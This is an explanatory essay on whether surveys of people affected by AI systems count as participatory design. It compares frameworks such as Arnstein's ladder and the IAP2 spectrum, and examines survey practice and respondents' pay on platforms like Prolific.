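# Whether Surveys of Affected People Count as Meaningful Participation in AI Development

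## Surveys and participation in AI development

In a survey, researchers ask many people a fixed set of questions and usually combine the answers into totals or averages. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to the censuses that early states used to plan food supplies, land and taxation. Computing researchers took it up in the 1980s. Companies, universities and governments now use surveys to learn what people expect of artificial intelligence (AI), what worries them and how they want AI systems to behave. Some describe the result as public participation.

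Participatory AI is the general term for efforts to involve people outside the development team in designing, building or governing AI systems. Whether surveys qualify is disputed. A questionnaire does involve outsiders in some sense, but Tahaei and colleagues write that a survey is often a paid, one-time transaction and so most likely belongs at the lowest level of participation.

Surveys are hard to classify partly because there is no agreed minimum standard for judging whether an activity is participatory, as *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) found. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a catalogue of 131 participatory projects, applies a fairly strict standard. It includes a project only if public documents show a mechanism through which affected people, their representatives or frontline staff can influence decisions, and it excludes user testing without such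 influence. Any survey of outsiders is participation of a sort under a loose definition, but under Mushkani's it counts only if the answers have a documented route into a decision.

### Who is affected, and what they can be asked

Affected people are those whose lives an AI system changes, whether or not they use it. In *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025), a proposal for assessing risks to rights under European Union law, the immigration officer overseeing an automated passport gate is its user, and the passenger walking through is the person subject to it. Similarly, when a doctor uses a system that recommends doses, *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) counts the patient and the patient's caregivers among the stakeholders.

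Some authors define who is affected much more broadly. The coding scheme in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, has categories for harm to individuals, to groups such as students or delivery drivers, to whole populations, to organisations, and to animals and plants. Not all of these can answer a survey, and some people who could answer one are unaware that a system has assessed them.

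No developer can ask everybody, so someone has to choose whom to ask. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) suggests four criteria: how much harm a group could suffer, how urgent its claim is, how legitimate that claim is, and how much power the group has. By these criteria, people awaiting trial have a strong claim when software affects their cases, because the harm would be direct and the matter is urgent.

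Commercial developers seem to involve the users of their systems more often than other people the systems affect. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems, most of them recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Typical end users had been involved in development in 58% of cases. While 32% of respondents said that their system affected people who do not use it, only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Among respondents who thought their system affected the public, 8% had involved it, compared with 2% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

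To see what people can be asked about, suppose a benefits office plans a model to estimate whether an applicant is eligible for support. Caseworkers will use the model, and its results will affect applicants and their families. The office could consult applicants at any of six stages.

| Stage | A question the office could put to applicants |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Should software have any part in deciding who receives support? |
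| Data | Which of the records we hold about you are wrong or out of date? |
| Model | Which is the worse mistake: paying someone who is not eligible, or refusing someone who is? |
| Interface | Does the refusal letter make clear what you can do next? |
| Evaluation | Was the decision in your own case correct? |
| Rules of behaviour | What should the system never do without a caseworker? |

The last stage matters most for chatbots, whose developers often write principles for them to follow. Tahaei and colleagues cite Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which the AI company Anthropic used survey responses to write such principles.

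It matters a good deal when developers ask, because an answer about a project's purpose could stop the project, whereas an answer about the letter can change only the letter. The evidence on timing is mixed. In Mushkani's catalogue, participation most often took place while organisers were formulating the problem (85 of 131 projects) or in governance (72). It was rare in model training (16) and model development (9). The practitioners whom Kallina and colleagues surveyed mostly involved outsiders late, through prototype trials (42%) or usability tests (41%). In ten follow-up interviews, nobody described setting a system's objective with its users or with affected non-users. Management, or a client's management, had normally set it.

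The two samples probably explain the difference. Mushkani collected projects with documented participation from public, civic and humanitarian settings, and cautions that the counts do not estimate how common anything is in the field as a whole. Kallina and colleagues asked about ordinary commercial work. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) describes a pattern closer to Kallina and colleagues' findings, in which organisers consult people during a single phase and leave experts to define the problem.

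### The Scandinavian standard

Critics of surveys borrow their standard from participatory design, which began in Scandinavian workplaces in the early 1970s. Employers were introducing computer systems, and trade unions, often working with researchers, wanted workers to have some control over the change. Magana Arango and Shilton's *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* describes how designers and workers built prototypes together, partly because older methods missed what workers knew about their jobs but had never written down. The aim was also political. Birhane and colleagues describe it as "workplace democracy", with workers having a greater say over wages and the allocation of tasks, and unions better able to bargain over new technology. Large American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 80s to improve office products and save time and money instead, and participants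 did not need to gain anything from it. A questionnaire fits easily into the American version but looks inadequate by the Scandinavian standard. That standard is demanding, though, since the workers had unions to negotiate for them and most people affected by an AI system have no such body.

### Two reasons for involving people

The reasons that developers and researchers give today for participation divide in the same way. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into instrumental and normative reasons. The instrumental reason is that participation leads to better outcomes, where "better" may mean that a system fits people's needs or that it brings its designers more profit or legitimacy. The normative reason is that people whom a technology will affect ought to have a say in it, whether or not this improves the product. For data-driven projects,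 Fassbender and Henderson (2024) propose a finer division into motives of value, effectiveness and efficiency, which in effect splits the instrumental reason in two.

Official guidance usually gives the normative reason for involving stakeholders. Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision power. Among the practitioners, only 11% gave agency for the people affected as a motive, while 58% gave understanding stakeholders' needs, the most common motive.

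A survey can serve the first reason but not the second. Suppose the benefits office sends 2,000 past applicants a questionnaire asking how often their income changes, which documents they struggle to obtain and whether they understood the last letter they received. Four in ten reply that their pay varies from month to month. The designers therefore drop their plan to judge eligibility on the latest month's income and use a six-month average instead, and the model wrongly refuses fewer people. The survey succeeded by the instrumental standard, and it would be unfair to say it was just for show.

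But the office had decided to build the model before it wrote the survey. An applicant who thought that no software should judge such claims had nowhere to say so. The office also decided alone which findings to act on, and it could have dropped the one about irregular pay without telling anyone. Much as before the survey, the applicants supplied information and the office made the decisions.

A defender of the office could answer that a right to a say is only a right to be heard, and that the office did listen. Much of the disagreement about surveys is over what having a say means. If it means that someone takes one's view into account, a well-run survey may be enough, but if it means a share in the decision, the office would also have to bind itself in some way to the answers.

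The two reasons also lead to different conclusions about substitutes for surveys. If the office wants only to know how often incomes change, payroll records might be more accurate than 2,000 people's memories, and then it has no need to ask anyone. Delgado and colleagues note that some researchers have begun using language models to generate stand-in answers for user research. On the instrumental view, whether this is acceptable depends on how accurate the answers are. On the normative view, even accurate answers would not be an adequate substitute, because simulated applicants have no claim to a say and the real applicants still have not had one.

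### How common surveys are

Surveys are the usual method in research on what the public thinks of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications from 2011 to 2025, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and a further 12.4% on survey experiments, in which researchers vary what different respondents see. Van Berkel and colleagues, cited by Tahaei and colleagues, had earlier found surveys in 130 of 200 papers on how people perceive the fairness of AI. Both shares are high partly because of how the reviewers chose their papers, since a search for "public attitudes" will mostly turn up surveys.

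Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) report in *Studying People to Study AI* that research with human subjects, including surveys, is rare in published work on AI safety and ethics. The 93 researchers they questioned in the field valued such research more than they practised it, and named lack of time as the main obstacle, followed by lack of funding. Online questionnaires are among the cheaper ways to hear from people, which may explain some of their appeal.

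Surveys do not dominate the projects that present themselves as participatory. Magana Arango and Shilton found that workshops (14%) and interviews (12%) were the most common methods across 95 such projects. Mushkani, whose catalogue includes those projects, classed only 6 of 131 as public consultations, though the definition used requires influence over decisions, which will exclude many surveys. These counts do not show how often developers survey affected people about a system still being built and then call the survey participation. The closest figure is from Kallina and colleagues, who found that 5% of the practitioners they studied used any method that involved the public.

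### The 2024 review

The fullest review of the surveys themselves is by Tahaei and colleagues, who also ran a pilot survey. They searched the conference publications of the ACM, a computing society, and two journals, *AI and Ethics* and *AI & Society*, for papers reporting surveys of the public about AI. The search covered January 2022 to January 2024, except at two AI ethics conferences, where they set no date limit. They excluded papers that reused old survey data and surveys that sought neither a representative sample nor a large reach. Of the 44 remaining papers, 29 came from the two journals.

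These papers contained 58 mainly quantitative studies, with a median of 607 participants and a range from 57 to 47,951. The selection rule partly explains this, since a small survey that researchers had developed with one neighbourhood or patient group was unlikely to qualify. Fourteen papers claimed samples that were representative of a national population or matched to a census. Tahaei and colleagues object that the word "representative" was used inconsistently, creating an illusion of representation. Eleven papers had no author from the country under study, and 35 did not report whether respondents were paid.

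Tahaei and colleagues describe the figure most relevant to participation in two different ways. Their results state that 38 of the 44 papers "did not report any testing of the study materials before data collection", while their introduction states that the same 38 papers "lacked feedback from participants during the design stage". The first claim does not establish the second, because researchers may test a questionnaire without reporting it. They may also test it only on fellow experts, which gives participants no voice. Even a trial run with ordinary respondents usually shows which wording confuses people, and seldom lets them change the topic. The review establishes a gap in reporting. Most of these researchers probably never asked respondents what the survey should cover, but the count does not prove it.

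Almost no papers repeated a survey. One reported four rounds of the same survey, and another compared answers before and after the 2020 US elections. Two more mentioned being part of an annual series but did not say whether the questions had stayed the same. Most of the others collected data only once, so respondents had no later round in which to react to the findings or revise their opinions as the technology changed.

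Tahaei and colleagues nonetheless say explicitly that they do not want researchers to abandon surveys. They want researchers to design surveys with the communities concerned and to be more careful about what they claim for the results. They doubt that better design would be enough, because even a "perfect" survey would not determine what powerful institutions do with the answers.

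## Where participation frameworks place a survey

Several published frameworks sort participation into levels or kinds. Tahaei and colleagues rely on two of them when they place surveys at "the minimum level", but other frameworks put surveys elsewhere. To compare the frameworks on a single case, suppose the benefits office paid each past applicant a small fee to fill in its questionnaire, changed the income rule in response, and never contacted the applicants again.

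### Arnstein's ladder

The oldest framework is the eight-rung scheme in Sherry Arnstein's 1969 paper *Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in the US government's Model Cities programme, which aimed to revive poor urban neighbourhoods. Federal anti-poverty policy called for "maximum feasible participation", and officials and residents disagreed bitterly about what that required. Arnstein argued that participation is a form of power, and that people participate when they help to set goals, allocate money and run programmes. She called the process an "empty ritual" if it left power where it was.

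Each rung of Arnstein's ladder stands for an amount of power over the outcome. On the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, officials involve people in order to "educate" or "cure" them, which Arnstein does not count as participation. The next three are degrees of tokenism. Officials tell people about their rights and options (informing), ask for their opinions (consultation), or let them give advice but keep the right to decide (placation). Only the top three rungs give citizens a share in decisions. In a partnership they can negotiate with officials, with delegated power they hold most of the deciding seats, and with citizen control they run the programme.

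Arnstein lists attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings as the most frequent methods of consultation. The office's questionnaire therefore belongs on the fourth rung, which is halfway up the ladder but still tokenism. Arnstein writes that asking for opinions can be "a legitimate step" toward full participation, but that it is "still a sham" if officials combine it with nothing else, because people have no assurance that anyone will take their views into account. The applicants did get a better income rule, but they had no such assurance when they answered, and the office invited them to nothing further. If the office had then negotiated the model's design with them, the questionnaire would have been a step toward partnership.

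Tahaei and colleagues correctly report that Arnstein places consultation on the fourth rung of her ladder, but they slightly change her account of its purpose. They describe consultation as a legitimate step toward understanding people's perspectives, while Arnstein described it as a step toward people's full participation, which is a more demanding purpose.

A survey can also fall below the fourth rung. Arnstein describes manipulation as turning participation into public relations, for instance when officials appoint residents to a committee to engineer their support. If the benefits office had written its questions to produce a favourable headline about its new model, "manipulation" would describe the survey better than "consultation", although the form might have looked much the same to applicants.

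*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a thesis on AI and public space, applies the ladder to AI governance. It places user surveys in the tokenistic middle, with one-off consultations and transparency reports, unless they create an enforceable right of influence. It also reworks the ladder into four tiers according to who holds authority over an AI system. In the first, people are only consumers of the system. In the second, a private organisation gathers their feedback but keeps control. In the third, government sets the rules and participation mostly means consultation. In the fourth and highest, communities hold formal authority, for example through joint ownership of datasets and rights of audit. A survey's tier therefore depends less on its wording than on who commissions it, so the same questionnaire would belong to the second tier if a software company sent it out and to the third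 if the benefits office did.

### Work, consultation and justice

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) provides one of the two frameworks behind the claim about the minimum level. It distinguishes three forms of participation. Participation as work is the labour people put into producing and improving AI systems, often without pay or even awareness. Examples include labelling images, solving the picture puzzles that websites use to tell humans from bots, and carrying a phone whose movements feed a traffic forecast. Participation as consultation covers short, occasional projects in which designers ask various groups for input through workshops, design sprints or online platforms for collecting ideas. Participation as justice means long-term partnerships with frequent contact and mutual benefit.

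None of their examples is a survey, so one has to place it by analogy. The office's questionnaire looks most like consultation, since it was brief, happened once and concerned a project the office controlled. The fee alone does not make answering it participation as work, because most of the labour they describe is unpaid. How the organisers use the answers seems a better test. If a company pays people to choose the better of two chatbot replies and then trains the chatbot on their choices, the respondents are producing training data, which is participation as work even if the company calls the task a survey.

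Tahaei and colleagues describe the three forms as levels. Sloane and colleagues do not present them as a strict scale. They give different advice for each form, rather than advice to move up from one to the next, as one would expect if the forms were levels. People who contribute labour should be able to consent, opt out and receive compensation. Consultation should suit its context, and partnerships for justice should be genuine and lasting.

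"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" clearly presents justice as the best of its three forms of participation. It associates justice with designing *with* people, and work and consultation with designing *for* them. It also expresses doubt that companies can achieve justice, on the grounds that genuinely just products seem impossible under the commercial pressures on machine learning. It leaves open whether consultation ranks above work. Unpaid, unnoticed labour seems worse than being consulted, but a well-paid image labeller who can refuse the job may be better off than someone who gives up an evening for a workshop whose organisers ignore the results.

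The later published version of *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) explains why it counts labour as participation. Machine learning depends on detailed, intimate data about people, which ties developers to those people about as closely as participatory research would. Calling both participation draws attention to the imbalance of power and to what developers owe in return. On this view, a company that describes its survey as participation has admitted to an obligation, though companies more often use the word to claim credit.

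### Three aims of participation

Birhane and colleagues sort participation by purpose and place surveys under process improvement. Participation for algorithmic performance improvement makes a dataset or model better, typically through small tasks such as labelling, and the researcher fixes everyone's role beforehand. Participation for process improvement gathers insights that inform the overall design, through user feedback, surveys, focus groups and user experience studies. Participation for collective exploration starts from a community's own needs and goals, and the community may conclude that it does not want the product.

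A survey therefore belongs in the middle group, process improvement. Birhane and colleagues write that this kind of participation leaves some room to change a project's goals and usually aims at mutual benefit, which makes it more reciprocal than participation for better algorithms. Designers still set the agenda and make the major decisions, and participants cannot ask whether the service should exist. The office's questionnaire fits this description closely, and the applicants had no say in whether the service should exist either.

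The three groups are roughly in order of increasing influence, but Birhane and colleagues define them by motive and describe them as overlapping, without sharp boundaries. A questionnaire about which records are wrong could serve the first and second aims at once. In principle, a community could also use a survey for collective exploration, if it wrote the questions itself and wanted to find out what its own members thought. Birhane and colleagues say that this kind of participation is rare in AI, partly because it is slow and the field values efficiency and performance.

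Birhane and colleagues warn in their main text against conflating participation with consultation, inclusion or labour, whereas Sloane and colleagues treat labour and consultation as forms of participation. But in their appendix, where the three aims appear, Birhane and colleagues list surveys and data labelling as participation. They probably use the word more loosely there, to cover whatever people in the field call participation, and mean effective participation in the main text. Anyone who cites their paper for or against surveys should say which sense they mean.

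### Four modes, from consulting to owning

The other framework behind the claim comes from Delgado and colleagues, who compared nine traditions of participation, including participatory design, social choice theory and theories of deliberation. They arranged what they found as a grid. Along one side run four modes:

- Organisers *consult* people, for instance by asking them to rank policies.
- They *include* people by having them deliberate about options that someone else has defined.
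- They *collaborate* with people who help to create the candidate designs.
- People *own* the process when they shape its procedures and decide its outcome.

The other axis has four questions about a project: why it needs participation, what is open to discussion, who is involved, and what form their involvement takes.

Ranking policies on a questionnaire is the framework's own example of consulting, so this kind of survey falls in the lowest mode. But a survey can be consultative in one row of the grid and somewhat better in another. If the benefits office had asked applicants whether it should use a model at all, it would have opened more of the project to their input, although still through a questionnaire. If a claimants' association had chosen the respondents, the answer to who is involved would also have changed.

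Delgado and colleagues found that most current projects were consultative, and they would clearly like to see more. Still, they call their scheme "descriptive" and say explicitly that handing ownership to stakeholders need not be the right goal for every project. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reads their paper as a call to stop treating participation as all-or-nothing and to match the approach to the goals. They also report a demanding standard from the literature they reviewed: people are fully empowered only when they decide on both the system and the process that produces it. A questionnaire written entirely by its organisers could not meet that standard, whatever its subject.

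### The IAP2 spectrum

Public agencies often use a scheme from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). It has five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Each level has a goal and a promise that organisers make to the public. At the highest level, empower, they promise, "We will implement what you decide" (IAP2, 2022). At the collaborate level, they promise to adopt people's advice as far as possible, and at the involve level, they promise that the options under consideration will reflect people's concerns.

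IAP2's participation spectrum lists surveys, focus groups and public meetings as example techniques for the consult level. At that level, organisers promise to keep people informed, listen to and acknowledge their concerns, and report back on how their input influenced the decision. *Going public* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of participation in commercial AI labs, includes a version of the spectrum for decisions about data, which also lists consumer surveys at the consult level.

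The duty to report back is easy to overlook. The benefits office changed the income rule because of the survey but never told the applicants. It gathered feedback, as the consult level requires, but kept only part of that level's promise. It also fell short of the inform level below, which promises to keep people informed. A survey can thus count as consultation by its technique even though the organiser breaks the promise that goes with it. This is probably the normal case for AI surveys, since Tahaei and colleagues find that respondents usually have no way to learn the results without searching for them.

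### Is a survey the minimum?

| Framework | Levels or kinds | Where the office's survey falls | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnstein | Eight rungs, from manipulation to citizen control | Fourth rung, consultation | Officials hear opinions and remain free to ignore them |
| Sloane and colleagues | Work, consultation, justice | Consultation, or work if the answers become training data | One brief contact about a project the designers control |
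| Delgado and colleagues | Consult, include, collaborate, own | Consult, the lowest mode | People state preferences and designers decide |
| IAP2 | Inform, consult, involve, collaborate, empower | Consult, second of five, with the promise partly broken | The office sought feedback but did not report back |
| Birhane and colleagues | Better algorithms, better process, collective exploration | Better process, the middle group | Answers inform the design within limits the designers set |

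A survey is the minimum form of participation in Delgado and colleagues' framework. It is also the minimum in Sloane and colleagues' framework, but only if one treats work and consultation together as the bottom of a scale, as Tahaei and colleagues do. It is not the minimum in the other three frameworks.

Much of this disagreement is about where each scale begins. Delgado and colleagues describe ways of involving people in design, so their scale starts at consultation and has no category for merely informing people or manipulating them. Arnstein wanted to expose sham participation, so she put three rungs below consultation. Without those rungs, a survey would be at the bottom of her ladder too. Whether a survey is the minimum therefore depends partly on what the framework leaves out.

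The frameworks all agree that organisers who run an ordinary survey keep the decision for themselves. On Arnstein's ladder, a survey is two rungs below the point at which citizens can negotiate. In IAP2's terms, the organisers have promised only to listen and report back. A defender of surveys can reasonably object to the word "minimum", but would have much more trouble finding a framework in which answering a questionnaire gives people a share in the decision, unless the organisers have also agreed to be bound by the result.

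### Judging by ten axes

A framework can judge several features of a survey separately instead of combining them into one position on a single scale. Delgado and colleagues do this to a degree, and they name the political scientist Archon Fung's three-dimensional "democracy cube" as a forerunner. Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023) go further in *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*. They reviewed the literature, compared existing methods for asking people about their values, and proposed ten axes for evaluating how people without technical training take part.

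Tahaei and colleagues adopted these axes because they are more detailed than the other frameworks and also cover the qualities that Birhane and colleagues emphasise. Drawing on the papers they had reviewed and their own six-country pilot survey, they assessed surveys in general roughly as follows.

| Axis | How a typical AI survey does |
|---|---|
| Representation | Researchers often claim a "representative" sample without using the word consistently. |
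| Stage | Surveys mostly come early, to collect attitudes that may inform products or policies. |
| Setting | Respondents answer online, often on unreported terms of payment. |
| Resources | Recruitment, fees and staff cost money, and few papers give the details. |
| Communication | It runs one way, from respondent to researcher, and is transactional in tone. |
| Elicitation | Researchers use one method, once, under time limits that may tire respondents. |
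| Conflict resolution | There is none, since researchers turn the answers into statistics without any discussion. |
| Feedback | Respondents may get a comment box but cannot influence the final report. |
| Empowerment | It is unclear what respondents gain, while researchers get publications and companies get data. |
| Evaluation | Outsiders often lack the materials and data they would need to check the work. |

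This is more informative than a rung because it shows which faults an organiser could fix. Sending respondents a short, readable summary would improve communication and part of feedback with little effort. Publishing the questionnaire would help with evaluation. But an organiser who wants respondents to resolve conflicts has to add another method, because people who answer separately and only once cannot discuss their disagreements.

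The finding that surveys come early seems to contradict the evidence from practitioners, who mostly reported involving outsiders late. The likely explanation is that the academic surveys ask about technologies in general, such as self-driving cars, rather than about a system that a particular company is building. Opinions about self-driving cars in general may come early and still not reach anyone who can act on them.

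The evidence on feedback is ambiguous too. In their pilot, Tahaei and colleagues gave respondents an email address for questions, and nobody wrote. An address on a consent form may be a poor way to invite feedback, or people who had been paid for their time may have been content with no further involvement.

The larger difficulty is that the ten axes describe a survey without determining whether it is participatory. The list doesn't specify how much each axis should count, or how badly a survey can do on one before it stops being participation. The axes also differ in kind. Setting and resources mostly describe a survey's circumstances, whereas empowerment concerns what people can change. A well-funded survey with a good sample and published data could do reasonably well on half the axes and still give respondents no influence. Anyone using the axes to decide whether a survey is participatory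 has to say which ones are essential.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge this. They offer seventeen questions for anyone planning a participatory project, though they say the list is not complete. The questions include whether participants can question whether the product should exist, how the process allows for disagreement, what participants will own, and whether the contact will happen once or recur. The benefits office would have had awkward answers to all four, but it could have found that out before sending anything out, when such questions are most useful.

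### Objections to ladders

Arnstein anticipated some criticism of the ladder, writing that in the real world there might be 150 rungs with less sharp distinctions between them. The same practice can also appear on several rungs. For example, an agency might hire poor residents for their skills or to silence them. The same is true of surveys. Tompkins County's *Public Participation Toolkit* lists them under three of IAP2's five levels: consult, involve and collaborate. Placing surveys on the fourth rung is therefore shorthand for how officials usually use them. A defender of the ladder can accept this without giving up much, because the rungs measure power over the outcome, and one can still ask how much power a given survey gave the people who answered it.

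A more serious complaint is that a ladder divides everyone into the powerful and the powerless. Arnstein conceded that each group contains competing interests, but justified the division on the grounds that each side really does see the other as a single bloc, with residents seeing "the system" and officials seeing "those people". That is plausible for a neighbourhood facing city hall, but less so for the people affected by a chatbot, who are scattered and may have little in common. Even in the benefits office, applicants who want quick decisions and applicants who fear wrongful refusals might want different models. A ladder can show that applicants as a group gained power, but not which applicants did.

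A scale of power also leaves out learning. Birhane and colleagues value collective exploration partly because it helps people understand one another and unfamiliar matters, and they treat this understanding as a goal in its own right. Two projects might give residents equal power even though people changed their minds in only one of them. Counting learning would not help surveys much, however, because respondents who never see the results learn almost nothing from one another, even if the organiser learns a good deal.

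The most common objection is that a higher level of participation is not always better. IAP2 states that different levels are legitimate depending on the goals, the time and resources available, and how much concern a decision arouses. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service adds in *Spectrum of engagement* that when the public has no opportunity to influence a decision, an agency should inform people honestly. Ada Lovelace Institute likewise says that its own spectrum and IAP2's show degrees of participation without attaching a value to each, whereas Arnstein is critical of the lower rungs. On this view, the benefits office can legitimately consult applicants about the wording of a letter, as long as it does not claim to have collaborated with them.

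Some decisions should not be left to any participatory project. Birhane and colleagues argue that private or parallel bodies cannot substitute for democratic institutions, especially on matters such as the coercive enforcement of law. A company that gave a panel of users complete control over a policing system would reach the top of the ladder, but it would also take decisions about policing away from the voters and legislators who ought to make them.

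Some practitioners object that full participation would demand too much of participants' time. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that it would mean people coming to the office and making every decision until they had no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues seem right to call this a straw man that helps justify a diluted version of participation. Citizen control never required every citizen to attend every meeting, just as a trade union doesn't require all its members to sit at the bargaining table. The researcher does have a point about time, though. Someone with two jobs may reasonably prefer ten minutes on a questionnaire to a seat on a board, and a ladder doesn't account for that preference.

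Defenders of the ladder answer the argument that levels should suit their context by asking who decides what is suitable. IAP2 says its spectrum helps in selecting the public's role, but the organiser normally makes that selection. A company short of time can conclude that consultation suits its goals and resources, and the spectrum gives the people it consults no way to object. Mushkani thinks the ladder remains influential because it makes clear that participation is a distribution of power rather than a head count. Arnstein complained in 1969 that officials measured participation by how many people came to meetings or answered a questionnaire. A survey with tens of thousands of respondents would look impressive by that measure but would still be on the ladder's fourth rung.

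When IAP2's Canadian branch asked people what to change about its spectrum, participants liked the clarity and the one-page format, as IAP2 Canada reports in *Designed Spectrum Evolution*. They also wanted stronger promises to the public, a circular or graded layout instead of a straight line, and a rethink of the words "consult" and "empower". A new layout would answer the complaint that the levels look like steps to climb, but it would do nothing about organisers who break their promises. Landscape Partnership, in its *Spectrum of Public Participation*, warns that IAP2's scheme shows participation only at its most constructive and leaves out what happens when it is inauthentic or deficient. Arnstein's lower rungs were made for such cases and include a term for sending out a questionnaire merely to show that an office has asked. IAP2's five levels have no equivalent term.

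## Payment and one-time contact: when answering is work

Tahaei and colleagues criticise the "paid, one-time transaction". Payment and a single contact usually go together on the websites where researchers recruit respondents, but either can occur without the other, and they raise different problems.

### Answers as a purchase

Suppose the benefits office recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where "requesters" post small tasks and "workers" do them for money. Under the site's *Participation Agreement*, whatever a worker produces is a "work made for hire", and all rights in it pass to the requester as soon as the worker has done the task. A requester who rejects the result for good cause owes nothing. Workers are independent contractors, with no claim to holiday pay, sick leave or compensation for injury. Amazon takes no part in disputes between requesters and workers.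 It may keep work that passes through the site and use it to improve its machine learning products.

This is a purchase of data. The buyer specifies what it wants, receives it and pays, and the exchange is over. Selling opinions is respectable, but a sale ends obligations that participation would leave open. Applicants who had helped design the office's model could reasonably ask a year later what became of their suggestions. They would have much weaker grounds for asking if they had only been paid for their answers.

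Prolific's *Specialized Participant Terms* uses softer language, in which "participants" make "submissions" and receive "rewards". Yet Prolific's job-board advertisement, *Remote Study Participants*, presents the same activity as both a job and a way of having a say. It offers people with legal expertise competitive pay, flexible hours and work from home, along with a chance to influence future AI models.

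### What counts as labour

Sloane and colleagues count a wide range of activities as "participation as work". Some of it is paid piecework, such as labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset that much image recognition relies on. Birhane and colleagues report that more than 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 167 countries did that labelling. Much of the rest is unpaid. Web users produce training data as they click, and a single unexpected click can change a model's later behaviour. Users also correct a system's errors or put up with them. Fitting a system into daily life is work too, for instance when someone loses sleep over a new medical device or has to explain a chatbot's mistake to someone else.

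Like labelling, answering a questionnaire takes time and attention and produces something of value to whoever asked. A paid answer seems more like work than like a vote, though both express an opinion and nobody regards voting as a job. Those who count votes are bound by the total, while those who run a survey may use or ignore the answers, and the fee is often all that respondents can count on in return.

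Sloane and colleagues want consent, opt-outs and compensation for such labour. Their examples include a notice in Google Maps explaining how people's data trains its models, an alternative to picture puzzles as a security check, and no penalty for declining to leave a review. They also want support for content moderators and fair pay for the hidden workers behind supposedly automatic services.

A survey that pays respondents and gets their agreement to take part already meets most of these demands. Its respondents are better treated in this respect than people whose phones supply data for a traffic forecast. But their consent may not be well informed, since someone can agree to a study of attitudes to technology without learning that a company will cite the results to support a product. In Tahaei and colleagues' review, 20 of the 44 papers mentioned neither ethical approval nor informed consent,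 although some of those researchers may have obtained both.

Opting out of the office's questionnaire also does not let an applicant opt out of the model that will assess the claim. On a platform, people who do answer risk having their submissions rejected. The University of Pittsburgh warns researchers that a rejection lowers a worker's approval rating on Mechanical Turk, which can make other work harder to get, and that Prolific bans people with many rejections.

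These demands are standards for treating workers properly. An organiser could meet all of them and still only be buying data, though more decently, because meeting them does not give respondents a share in the decision.

### What respondents earn

Whether the compensation is fair depends on the amount, which researchers seldom disclose. Of the 44 papers in Tahaei and colleagues' review, 35 did not mention payment, two reported that participants were unpaid, four mentioned payment but omitted either the amount or how it compared with the local minimum wage, and three gave both.

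Tahaei and colleagues were more open about their own pilot survey. They paid $5, and respondents took 22 minutes on average, which works out to about $13.64 an hour. Completion times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 minutes, and a flat fee pays careful respondents less per hour than hasty ones. Someone who took 33 minutes earned about $9.09 an hour, while someone who finished in 11 minutes earned $27.27.

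The average was above what the platform asks for. Prolific sets a minimum of £6 or $8 an hour and recommends at least £9 or $12, based on the median time people actually take. It admits that some studies still underpay. The minimum had been £5 or $6.50 from 2014 until April 2022, when Haycraft Mee (2022) announced the increase on the company's blog.

Even the present minimum looks low compared with research that Prolific itself cites. In a 2025 study, Aksoy and Nevo examined the lowest rate at which people will take part and suggested practical minimums of roughly $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 for those lasting half an hour. Prolific warns that low pay draws answers from a narrower range of people. If low-paid answers turned out to be just as good, this argument about data quality would no longer hold, but low pay could still be criticized as unfair.

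Paying people in several countries is harder. Tahaei and colleagues paid the same $5 in Chile and the United States, and point out that the same hourly rate is worth different amounts in each because living costs and minimum wages differ. Their $13.64 would go further in Chile. If they had adjusted the fee to local wages, they would have paid Chileans less than Americans for the same answers, which would look odd in a survey meant to hear from both countries equally. Neither rule is clearly unfair, but when researchers don't report what they paid, readers can't tell which rule they followed, if any.

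### Survey sites as gig work

*Digital Labor* (2025) describes gig work as short-term, flexible jobs, often arranged through online platforms, for people who are not regular employees and lack the usual benefits. Paid surveys fit that description, even though Haycraft Mee writes that Prolific is not meant to be anyone's main source of income.

Conditions differ between platforms, and Prolific's are fairly good in some respects. Fairwork, a project that scores platforms on how they treat workers, has assessed it several times. Fairwork's *Prolific (Cloudwork)* credits the company with safeguards to ensure payment, clear contracts and, in some assessments, a way to appeal decisions, but never with worker representation or collective bargaining. Fairwork awards points only for verifiable evidence, so this does not prove that respondents have no representation.

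A respondent on a survey site can turn down a badly paid questionnaire but, unlike the unionised workers of early participatory design, cannot negotiate over its questions. Workers have built some collective tools. Birhane and colleagues mention Turkopticon, which lets Mechanical Turk workers support one another and assess the people who post tasks. It can help a worker avoid a bad requester, but it does not let workers help write the survey.

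The platforms also restrict contact. Prolific requires researchers to message participants through its own system, and only about matters directly related to the study. The UK government's contract *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* lets a public body recruit through Prolific, but the body must not try to identify participants and may message them only about the study. Tahaei and colleagues say that such platforms also discourage or forbid contact among workers. Some of these rules protect people's privacy, and respondents would probably be worse off without them. But the rules also make it difficult for a department to turn a group of thoughtful respondents into a standing advisory panel, or for respondents to discover that they share a complaint.

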